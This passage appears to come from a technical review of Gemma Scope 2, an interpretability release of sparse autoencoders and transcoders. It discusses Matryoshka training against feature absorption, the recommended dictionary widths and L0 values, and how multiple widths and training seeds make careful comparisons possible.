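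The case for Matryoshka training in this release comes from earlier research. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that the method reduces absorption, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it helps dictionaries detect more useful concepts. This is a reasonable way to choose an architecture, given how large the effect on absorption was in SAEBench, but users can't tell from the release how much absorption remains.

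The announcement also recommends a width of 262k and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding latents linked to a behaviour, including for steering. For tracing how a model computes an answer, it recommends transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and suggests a width of 16k when resources are limited. It gives no scores to support these recommendations, so they are best treated as advice from experience.

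Gemma Scope 2 makes careful comparisons easier. For four layers of each model, it includes residual stream dictionaries at four widths and three target values of L0, with several training seeds for one combination. Users can compare widths at a matched L0 and measure how much retraining alone changes a score, which Chanin's reruns of the two older dictionaries couldn't show.
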